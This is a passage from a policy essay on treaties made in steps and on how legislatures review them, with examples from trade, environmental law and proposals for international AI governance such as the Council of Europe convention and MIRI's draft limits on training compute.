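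Some intermediate rules are hard to administer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* notes that the US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test difficult to apply. Similarly, the parties to CITES tried to control the ivory trade with export quotas in the mid-1980s, but traders obtained papers for poached ivory, and in 1989 the parties banned all international trade in ivory.

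These mechanisms make a later step more likely but not certain. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, makes the same qualification about slippery slopes in general. People can also easily see a slope where there was none. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The official's commission was then concerned with children's access to cigarette machines, but it later banned smoking in public places, including restaurants and taverns. However, attitudes to smoking were changing across the country, and the commission might have passed the same ban without the earlier measure.

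### Jars of pennies

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the best-known experiments on whether reviewers notice gradual change. In the first, 76 people looked at photographs of jars that each held about $10 in pennies. In each of 16 rounds, they saw somebody's estimate of the amount and decided whether to approve it. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

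Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same estimates, all far too high. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of these estimates, compared with 24 percent for those who had seen the jump.

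Participants earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved. They faced a one-in-ten chance of being checked and a $5 penalty for approving an inflated estimate, so they might have approved estimates they knew were wrong. The later experiments tried to rule this out.

| What changed | Approval after a gradual rise | Approval after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Original payments | 52% | 24% |
| Fixed payment, whatever they approved | 31% | 16% |
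| $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

In another experiment, participants approved other people's estimates for twelve rounds and then made their own. The group that had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the other group guessed $10.23. If these results are right, the gradual rise distorted what people saw but did not make them believe the jars held $14. Paying people for accuracy greatly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

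The results now look unreliable. Max Bazerman writes in a February 2025 statement that a direct replication of one representative study did not confirm the original finding. The statement appears on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page where Francesca Gino's co-authors account for their data. Bazerman never had access to the raw data from any of the four experiments and no longer stands by the paper. The Atlantic (2025) reports that a Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies any wrongdoing.

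Studies of people's own dishonesty have conflicting results, so they do not fill the gap. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated at twice the rate of other groups when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. But in four studies of bribery, reported in PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017), people were more likely to pay a bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they approached it gradually. Deciding whether to cheat also differs from checking someone else's proposal, as a legislator does.

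There is somewhat better evidence that people find it hard to stop. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students put more money into a failing division when they had made the original decision to fund it themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plan was published in advance, found partial support for Staw's results. This suggests that people who approved a treaty's first step may be poor judges of the second. Elections help because new members have no earlier vote to defend.

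### Why legislatures might do better, or worse

Even if the jar experiments were successfully replicated, we would learn little from them about parliaments. Each participant worked alone, received no feedback until the end, and had to judge a quantity by eye. A treaty states its catch limit in tonnes, and anyone can look up last year's figure. Opposition parties have a reason to look, since they gain votes by showing that a government has given away more than it admitted. Industries that stand to lose will usually compare the figures too.

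However, the participants saw all 16 jars in one sitting. A treaty's steps may be five years apart, and many of those who voted on the first will have retired before the third. Newer members may see the current limit as normal. Legislators also have hundreds of other matters to attend to.

The cases so far include few reviewers who failed to notice where a series of steps was heading. American senators foresaw climate targets, members of the German parliament challenged NATO's new strategy, and opponents of the EU's agreement with Mercosur predicted that it would be split. In most of these cases, the reviewers understood the change but lacked the power or the votes to refuse it.

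That is weak evidence that inattention is the smaller problem, because a collection of famous disputes would leave out the small adjustments that no newspaper reported. Testing this properly would require taking a random sample of treaty amendments and asking legislators what they knew about each one when it took effect.

### What a long text can hide

Reviewers of a package can see the whole commitment at once, but it may be too long for them to read. In 1994 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader offered $10,000 to charity if a member of Congress would read the Uruguay Round agreement and answer twelve questions about it. Senator Hank Brown, a Colorado Republican who had supported free trade, answered all twelve correctly. Brown then announced that he would vote against the agreement. The Senate approved it by 76 votes to 24.

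This is only an anecdote, and Nader, who opposed the agreement, chose the questions. Members can also rely on staff and committees instead of reading everything. But the anecdote suggests that some of the 76 would have objected to particular provisions if they had known about them.

Staff and committees also need time to review a treaty. Britain and the EU agreed on their trade deal on 24 December 2020. The text ran to more than 1,200 pages, and the British Parliament passed the law to carry it out on 30 December, after one day of debate. One annex described Netscape Communicator, a program from the 1990s, as modern email software, apparently because somebody copied the passage from an older EU measure. The mistake was harmless, but the negotiators on both sides missed it, and they could have missed a more serious one.

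The American spending act that contained the limits on HFCs was even longer, at 5,593 pages. Both houses passed it on 21 December 2020, the day its full text appeared. Members could have read a separate bill on refrigerant gases in a morning, but it might never have reached a vote.

Reviewers can read even a very long treaty closely. The EU's agreement with Canada had about 1,600 pages, and in October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, delayed its signature over the provisions on investors. Wallonia won a statement on how to interpret the agreement and a Belgian promise to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement's investment tribunals were lawful. The text had been public for about two years. That time to read it, and Wallonia's power to block Belgium's signature, seem to have mattered more than the number of pages.

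Packages also attract more public attention. Before Congress voted on the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, Vice President Al Gore and the businessman Ross Perot debated it on television before an audience of millions. A broadcaster would probably not air a debate on the fourth adjustment to a tariff schedule. Viewers learned little about individual clauses, but they heard the two men argue about whether the country should make the whole commitment.

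Even reviewers who have read every page can end up far from what they want. In the earlier example, the legislature would accept a package of 7, because it would lose 3 from the package but 4 from having no treaty. With free steps of 3, it would have stopped at 3. A government that controls the agenda can therefore get more from a package than from steps, as long as the legislature would not lose more by accepting the package than by refusing it.

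Most American state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, largely because legislators used to attach unpopular measures to popular ones. The rule is meant to stop legislators from using packages to evade review. It would be hard to apply to treaties, because governments can often agree only by trading concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

### Ceilings, expiry dates and exits

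A legislature can protect itself by approving the whole programme in advance. In the example, it could allow the government to negotiate in steps but require a new vote before the total passes 4. Volokh recommends something similar for domestic law. *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes constitutions as a tool against the inefficiency, because people can safely accept a first measure if a constitution blocks the second.

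The ceiling has to be specific, like the dated schedule for ending textile quotas and unlike NATO's loosely worded treaty. A specific ceiling is hardest to write when governments proceed in steps because they do not yet know how much they will need. They can set a low ceiling and raise it later, provided that raising it takes a full vote.

An expiry date works differently because the process stops unless the government finds a majority to continue it. Congress has used expiry dates effectively in trade policy. It gives the president fast-track authority, under which it promises to vote on trade agreements without amending them, for only a few years at a time. The authority lapsed in 1994, the House rejected a renewal by 243 votes to 180 in 1998, and Congress did not restore it until 2002.

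But an expiry date is useful only if the commitment ends when the text expires. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers continued past its expiry date without another vote. A government may also schedule the renewal for a moment when letting the agreement lapse would cause chaos. The members are then in the same position as the legislature that loses 4 by stopping.

Letting parties leave freely addresses that problem directly, but it also removes part of a treaty's value, which comes from being hard to leave. If every party can leave whenever it likes, none of them can rely on the others, and companies will not build factories to suit rules that may be gone next year.

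Negotiators can avoid much of this conflict if they distinguish going back from going no further. In the example, they could set the legislature a penalty of 4 for returning from 3 to 0 but none for staying at 3. The partners could then rely on what the legislature had already accepted, and the legislature could take the first step without fear of having to take the third. Protocols that need ratification come close to this arrangement, but adjustments to the Montreal Protocol do not.

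Another instalment, *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, suggests coupling proposals so that a reform does not build momentum for only one side. In a treaty, each step would be a small package, such as a cut in the catch paired with money for the ports that lose work.

### The European rule against splitting projects

European environmental law addresses almost exactly this problem. A 1985 directive requires governments to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects before permitting them. For many kinds of project, governments may set thresholds to decide which ones need an assessment. This gives developers an incentive to divide a large project into pieces that each fall below the threshold.

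Ireland had set its thresholds by area alone, at 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forests and 100 for land reclamation. The Commission took Ireland to the Court of Justice, which ruled against it in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), Case C-392/96.

The evidence included a survey of the Burren, an area of limestone pavement in County Clare that is rich in rare plants and archaeological remains. The survey had found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each. Bulldozers had levelled the limestone to make pasture, and nobody had carried out any impact assessments. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, a company began cutting peat in 1994 on an area below the threshold. By the time anyone asked about an assessment, in 1996, the works covered more than 50 hectares. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project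 in the country had ever had an impact assessment.

Ireland replied that the Commission had shown only that people could abuse the thresholds, not that anyone had. It also pointed out that the cleared land was a tiny part of the Burren's 30,000 hectares, and that requiring assessments for very small plots would end the traditional cutting of turf for household fuel.

The judges held that the Commission did not have to wait for damage, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish rules. A government may not set a threshold that in practice exempts every project of a certain type, unless all the exempted projects taken together are unlikely to have significant effects. It must also make sure that developers cannot defeat the directive's purpose "by the splitting of projects".

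The CJEU did not require proof that anyone had intended to evade the rules. The Irish forestry threshold already counted neighbouring land that the same applicant had planted within three years, so it caught applicants who split a project into stages. The judges still found it inadequate, since several developers could each plant just under 70 hectares side by side. The same approach is sensible for treaties, because legislators can rarely prove why a government divided a commitment, but they can consider the parts together.

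A parliament could adapt the rule to any treaty with a number in it. For example, it might let delegates cut a catch limit by up to 10 percent each year but require a vote before the total reduction since its last vote passed 25 percent. Two cuts of 10 percent would bring the total to 19 percent, and a third cut would bring it to 27 percent, so the delegates would need another vote before the third cut. The American law on arms reductions has no such provision, and the Iran review act instead dealt with divided commitments by requiring all the pieces at once.

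Steps are harder to add up when they differ in kind. Hectares of limestone and hectares of bog share a unit, but an inspection right and a tariff cut do not. The baseline also matters, as in Ireland's argument about the Burren. The same 256 hectares are less than one percent of the whole area but could include most of a particular habitat. A legislature that wants a cumulative rule would have to choose its unit and starting date when it approves the treaty, before anyone knows whom each choice will favour.

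Somebody also has to enforce the rule. In July 2003 the European Commission asked the Court to fine Ireland €21,600 a day for failing to carry out the 1999 judgment, according to a ministerial statement to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2005). Ireland then brought in regulations with a general exemption only for peat extraction below 10 hectares. But in June 2026 the Commission referred Ireland to the Court again. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026) reports that significant extraction was continuing without planning permission or assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares.

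The state-owned peat company had stopped production and some other large operators had closed, but many others carried on. In 2024, according to The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court over failure to stop illegal peat* (2026), Ireland's environmental agency gave seven local authorities its files on 38 sample sites below 50 hectares so that they could act. Two years later, the Commission complained that the local authorities were still not enforcing the law.

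## Framework conventions and staged diplomacy on AI

Legislatures could still write a cumulative rule for AI before the steps begin, because governments have signed many declarations but only one broad treaty, which is not yet in force. Most proposals for what should come next involve steps of some kind.

### The case for a framework convention

Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a framework convention may be the most workable way to govern AI internationally. Governments would accept broad shared duties first and add protocols later, for example on safety testing.

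Villalobos and Maas, like Matz-Lück, use "piecemeal" for a treaty that settles one isolated issue and sets up no process for later agreements. A ban on one kind of weapon with no follow-up conference would be piecemeal in this sense, but a framework convention with protocols would not, even though states make it in steps. Villalobos and Maas are therefore defending the step-by-step method, though their title could be misread as rejecting it.

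One of their reasons is that governments may otherwise split into rival groups. The United States and its allies might agree on AI model safety rules light enough to protect their lead. China might organise poorer countries around a different treaty, with strict duties on risk and a promise to share AI's benefits. A single convention could include vague duties on both safety and benefit-sharing. This is a weak form of issue linkage, because at the framework stage neither side has received anything it could lose by walking away from the protocols.

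Their other main reason is uncertainty. They cite the Collingridge dilemma: a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects. Governments that wait can write better-informed protocols, while a rushed treaty might lock in poor rules for decades because treaties among many states are hard to amend. But the dilemma also counts against waiting, because the technology may be too entrenched to change by the time its effects are clear.

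*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for a Canadian think tank, describes such a convention in more detail. The convention would commit states to sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks and making legitimate decisions about the technology's future. The paper lists nine possible subjects for protocols, from access to AI tools to military use. It suggests leaving most new institutions to the protocols so that the convention can be signed quickly.

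The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. It might sort systems into four tiers:

| Assessed risk to global public safety | What states would have to do |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Nothing in common |
| Manageable | License developers and users under shared standards |
| Tolerable | Confine development and use to one international laboratory |
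| Unacceptable | Prevent development until the risk can be reduced |

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the convention and this protocol adopted as soon as possible. They also argue that countries are more likely to accept and honour a promise to share AI's profits if they make it before the profits arrive. If that is right, a framework that leaves the sharing rules for later misses the best time to agree on them.

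### Weak duties and long delays

Villalobos and Maas raise the main objections to their own proposal. The general duties in a framework convention are meant as a minimum, but some governments may do only that and put off the rest. Negotiators often choose a framework because they are deadlocked, and the same deadlock can hold up the protocols. Harm from AI may also come sooner than harm from climate change, or be harder to repair.

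The delays between framework conventions and their later agreements have been discouragingly long. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement took effect eleven and twenty-two years after the climate convention did. Two protocols to the 1992 biodiversity convention took effect ten and twenty-one years after it did. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the exception, having taken effect only a few months after its parent convention.

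These figures combine negotiation time with ratification time. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, less than four years after the climate convention took effect, and then needed more than seven years to bring it into force. About two-thirds of the delay therefore came after the text was finished, when legislatures could still refuse it. Proposals for faster AI protocols should specify which stage they would shorten, because skipping ratification would weaken review, while faster negotiations need not.

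### A hybrid convention

To reduce the delay, Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid like the Basel and tobacco conventions, with specific duties wherever states already agree. They suggest prohibiting some highly advanced systems from the start, including those that can make long-range plans, might pursue goals their makers did not intend, or would be very easy to misuse.

They seem too optimistic about how much states agree. Their evidence includes UN General Assembly resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a growing view that some systems or uses should be banned. Governments can support those adjectives without agreeing on which systems fail to meet them. A ban on AI that makes long-range plans would also now affect commercial products.

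Several other features of the hybrid would make the treaty more effective, but they affect review differently. The convention could list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. This would help legislatures by showing them the subjects of later protocols before they voted, much as the 1985 ozone resolution showed its readers that limits on CFCs were next.

Verification is more troubling. If governments cannot agree on a full verification system, Villalobos and Maas would start with a basic one that the conference of the parties could develop "without necessarily requiring a protocol". Parliaments would ratify a protocol, but without one, a parliament might approve a duty to answer questionnaires and later find that the conference had turned it into inspections of data centres.

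They would also make access to markets, or to some of AI's benefits, depend on compliance. That would give states a strong reason to join and obey, but states would also lose more by stopping after the first step, which is dangerous for a short-sighted legislature.

The safety protocol would delegate even more. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that, among other duties, states would enforce standards and policies "established by the international community", including risk thresholds and rules for companies that supply computing power. Suppose a parliament ratifies the protocol when its country's best model is in the second tier. If an international council later decided to tolerate less risk, the model could move to the third tier, and the company would have to stop running it. The parliament would have no say in that change unless the protocol gave it one.

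Cass-Beggs and colleagues want such decisions to come from a legitimate and globally representative process, with restrictions proportionate to the risk. A council like that might review the thresholds well, but it would be a different reviewer from the parliament, and a country's delegates could be outvoted in the council, as Austria's government was on the Mercosur agreement.

### The Council of Europe's convention

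The only broad AI treaty that governments have signed comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council began work on AI rules in 2019 and opened its framework convention for signature on 5 September 2024.

The framework convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must assess the risks of AI systems, and people whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to challenge its decisions. Each party must set up independent oversight and report on its progress within two years of joining.

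Most of this restates duties that the parties already had. According to the official explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), no provision is meant to create new human rights obligations, and a government whose existing laws are good enough can comply by keeping them. For a country with strong laws on privacy and discrimination, the treaty is therefore shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

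The convention has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Most training of new models happens at that stage, where limits on computing power would apply.

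The convention covers private companies when they act for public authorities. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose to take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, a 2024 law that already regulates companies.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, uses interviews with people involved in the negotiations to explain the exemptions. The Biden administration would accept binding duties only on the public sector's use of AI. Congress was still debating whether to regulate companies, and the negotiators did not want to act before Congress did. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. The European Commission wanted companies covered by default but gave way to attract more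 signatories.

The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. But EU governments had not given the Commission a mandate to include it. In both disputes, domestic reviewers narrowed the treaty before they were asked to approve it.

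The public had less influence. Hoxtell reports that 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend plenary sessions, but governments excluded them from the drafting group and classified its documents. Campaigners still won some changes, including a requirement for impact assessments. Their complaint about secrecy is fair, but it would apply equally to a package negotiated the same way.

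### Ratifications and later instruments

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

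The EU signed the convention on behalf of its 27 member states, none of which has signed separately. Their national parliaments therefore had no vote on ratification, as with an EU-only trade agreement. The European Parliament reviewed the convention instead, giving its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). National parliaments probably lost little, because the AI Act already contained stricter rules.

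The United States signed the treaty under Biden, but Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. More than two years after signature, the treaty had still not received five ratifications, although it exempts the most sensitive subjects and requires little that is new. This counts against the idea that a modest first step will at least be quick. But the delay may have little to do with opposition, since parliaments have no reason to hurry over a treaty that changes so little.

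There are only faint signs of a next step. The preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues". An earlier Council of Europe draft was more definite, mentioning binding or non-binding instruments for particular sectors. The conference of the parties is supposed to consider additions, but it will not exist until the convention is in force. Meanwhile, a new committee has looked after the convention since January 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*.

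The most concrete plan is to apply the convention to AI in education. The Council of Europe has instructed a committee to propose a draft legal instrument for this purpose. The instrument would count as a second step, but it would be far from a protocol on advanced models.

An amendment to the convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one parliament can block a formal change for everyone. Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, cannot be blocked by a single country. The conference can still recommend how parties should interpret and apply the convention, and treaty conferences have often used such decisions to add to existing duties.

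The first parties will have unusual influence over how the conference works, because they must agree on its rules by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. According to a decision on EUR-Lex, the EU will seek 27 votes, one for each member state. If the convention began with the minimum of five parties, including the EU, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes. The other four could refuse this, but countries that joined later would do so after the rules were settled.

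The convention is also harder to join than its supporters suggest. Under the final text, a state outside the Council of Europe that did not help negotiate it needs an invitation, and every existing party must consent. Hoxtell nevertheless describes the convention as universally open, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues had expected it to be open to all countries. Because of this restriction, Villalobos and Maas do not regard it as the global framework they want. They note that India has stayed out of the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention partly because it had no role in writing it. China did not take part in the AI negotiations, so this convention is unlikely to be a first step towards an agreement that includes both leading AI powers.

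### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have proceeded in much smaller steps. In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The meeting produced no agreement.

Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, the first time their governments had made this commitment together. But the United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the understanding did not require it to change anything, and the two governments did not agree on any way to check compliance.

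The next step came in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Officials had met in Geneva two years earlier, so the ministry may have meant the first with the present American administration. The nuclear understanding had not led quickly to anything larger.

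Trump's public position was quite different from that of his Treasury secretary, Bessent, who had just proposed a new channel to Beijing. That week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi then spoke of keeping AI under human control.

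An agreement to notify other governments of AI accidents would probably not need a vote in Congress. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents, and that agreement took effect when they signed it, as an AI version could. Telling another government about an accident does not restrict anyone's AI, so opponents would have little to object to beyond the lack of review outside the executive branch.

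The reports of serious incidents could later be useful evidence for anyone who wanted limits, just as monitoring helped persuade European governments to cut acid rain. Congress would therefore have good reason to ask about the channel even if it seemed harmless. A channel run by the Treasury would not normally fall under the reporting exception for military and intelligence arrangements.

### The fear of containment

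China's complaint in Geneva about American restrictions reflects a wider suspicion that safety rules could be used to hold the country back. One of Xi's main requests in September 2026 was looser controls on advanced chips. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned the Security Council that week against using safety rules to keep technology from other countries. Pakistan is a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries, so its statement is useful but indirect evidence of China's view.

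The history of the chip controls makes the suspicion understandable. American officials called their October 2022 restrictions narrow, then widened them in 2023 and 2024. The controls were unilateral, and China never consented to them, but a government that has watched "narrow" restrictions grow may expect the same of a safety agreement. Villalobos and Maas themselves think an American-led treaty might be written to preserve its members' lead.

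A Chinese official could therefore reject a small step for the same reason as a legislature that anticipates the later ones. The remedy might be similar. For example, the two governments could agree that neither may use incident reports to justify new export controls, and that any limit on AI training needs a separate agreement. Either side could still break the promise, but the other would at least have a specific violation to object to.

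Narrow talks can also fail for unrelated reasons. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. If a similar dispute arose, it would be just as hard to separate AI incidents from the rest of the relationship.

### Who wants steps and who wants a treaty

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that governments proceed in steps. They would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for governments to share incident reports quickly.

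The first of these steps would be easy to accept partly because it would change little. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits making such weapons by any method. Its history also shows the risk of leaving verification for later. The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to check compliance, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

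Training the largest AI models takes large data centres, while a germ can be grown in a small laboratory, so AI may be easier to monitor in that respect. This would help to verify a limit on training, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on one use of a finished model, which is the first step in Amodei's series.

Amodei and Altman also have a commercial interest in what the rules require. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies would find it easiest to comply with extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace. Clement Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a greater danger than powerful AI itself. The steps may still be sound, but a legislature should ask smaller companies what they expect the later steps to cost.

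Villalobos and Maas support a broader treaty built in stages, as do Cass-Beggs and colleagues. Others want firm restrictions at the start. The proposals that Villalobos and Maas survey include global moratoria on particular systems and a convention with strict safety rules for certain kinds of AI development.

The disagreement is partly about what governments would do with the time that small steps take. If they used an alert system to learn which dangers were real, they might agree to limits they would refuse today. But companies would keep building more capable systems in the meantime, and a notification agreement would not slow them. People who expect severe harm within a few years have good reason to want limits in the first agreement.

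Few people seem to have claimed directly that small AI agreements are designed to escape review. Pakistan's warning concerned who would lose access to technology, and campaigners in the Council of Europe's negotiations objected to secrecy and exemptions. Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" was aimed at international control in general. One reason may be that governments have taken too few steps for critics to object to them as a series. The closest thing to a direct accusation concerned a public appeal.

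### The call for red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The organisers gave examples of what governments might prohibit, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. They did not commit the signatories to a particular list of prohibitions.

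A critic in an online discussion objected that almost none of the examples had a clear trigger. AI was already used for mass surveillance, and its ability to copy itself was improving gradually, with no obvious point at which it crossed a line. To show how little the format ruled out, the critic invented red lines against AI that threatens many people's jobs, spreads inaccurate information or takes scarce water from nearby communities. The critic said that leaving the call so broad felt "quite sneaky" and warned that signatories would later discover they had endorsed very different things.

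An organiser replied that the call was a first step and that choosing the best red lines would come second. The call already asked for prohibitions backed by enforcement, which most AI rules lack. The organiser accepted that negotiating the details could be painful, but pointed out that governments had done it in other treaties. The organiser also thought the publicity was worth having even if no agreement followed.

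The reply is reasonable for an appeal that binds nobody. People often support a treaty on landmines or tobacco before anyone has drafted one, and a signatory who dislikes the eventual list can say so. But the critic is right that famous names can be misused. If campaigners later cited those names in support of a specific ban, they would be claiming approval for something the signatories had never seen.

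Vagueness would be more serious in a treaty, because a state that ratified it would be bound. The organiser argued that a threshold can be useful even if the exact number is arbitrary, and gave the example of limiting the chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear plant to one in 10,000 a year. The organiser also thought the treaty would not need to define each red line precisely, because a technical body could do that and update the definitions as the science changed. A parliament would then be voting on whether to ratify the treaty before the technical body had defined the red lines precisely.

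## AI compute limits that can change after signature

Limits on computing power avoid some of this vagueness because they start from an exact number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. But most proposals let somebody change the number after governments have joined. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals whose starting limits range from 10^21 FLOP (a one followed by 21 zeros) to 10^25. It notes that governments would have to revise any such limit from time to time as training methods improve.

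*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to do it safely. Its fifteen draft articles would form a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt the advance of general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

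### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A government must report a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing. Smaller runs need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

Companies had already trained models above the draft's main limit of 10^24 FLOP when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The draft would let companies keep running those models but not train new ones on the same scale.

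To check compliance, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An undeclared cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

### Who could change the limits

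Article III creates a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. It also creates a technical body led by a director-general appointed by the council. The technical body may revise definitions and methods, including the FLOP thresholds, but either government can veto a revision.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change a threshold, the permitted cluster size or the boundary of forbidden research. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The draft is unclear about whether one government's veto could end such a change sooner.

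Under Article XIV, amendments to the articles themselves take effect when the council agrees by consensus. The council must send the other parties the proposed text and its reasons. Those parties can suggest their own amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

Suppose Brazil's congress approved the agreement, and two years later the United States and China agreed to amend it to set stricter rules for chip factories. The amendment would bind Brazil even though neither its government nor its congress had accepted it. The agreement would not give the US Congress a vote either, although the American statute on arms reductions might require one for some changes.

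Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that fewer members can respond faster and that requiring consensus would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. They expect other powerful states to negotiate for seats. Their account of how the two leading AI powers would behave is probably realistic, but it gives a smaller country little reason to think its consent would count after it signs.

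A country could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or permanently disable them. Even after it left, the other parties could sabotage or, as a last resort, attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was using them to develop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit terms go further than those they found in past treaties.

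Few governments would accept that consequence just to protest against a lower threshold. In the earlier example of a legislature that wants 4, that consequence is equivalent to a very large penalty for stopping, so a legislature that looks ahead has good reason to bargain hard before it joins.

### An earlier version

An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that version, the council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect. A conference of all parties, with one vote each, can revise the annexes on the council's recommendation.

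The director-general has the same thirty-day power in this version. But if the council cannot reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could make a lower threshold permanent over American or Chinese objections.

The later draft removes that risk for the two leading powers by taking away nearly everyone else's vote. Neither version gives legislatures a role in later changes.

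A footnote to the earlier version says that governments might prefer smaller steps, which would let AI research continue but keep open the option of stopping it. The drafters did not recommend this approach, because they thought the situation was "already clearly out-of-hand". MIRI's later draft includes a sequence of such steps in an appendix, but describes it as "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

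### The six stages

| Stage | What governments would do | Likely approval in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | Issue a US-Chinese declaration against certain uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; begin tracking chips | None for a political declaration |
| 2. Transparency | Open secure channels; exchange yearly confidential reports on important systems and data centres; give notice of large training runs | None for a voluntary exchange; perhaps a statute to make companies report |
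| 3. Negotiation | Negotiate the full set of limits and test ways to check chip use | Perhaps a statute for inspections of private sites |
| 4. Agreement | Put the whole agreement into effect | The Senate or both houses, and a law to carry it out |
| 5. Preparation | Work on controlling AI, job losses, misuse and concentrated power; adapt the agreement | None under the agreement |
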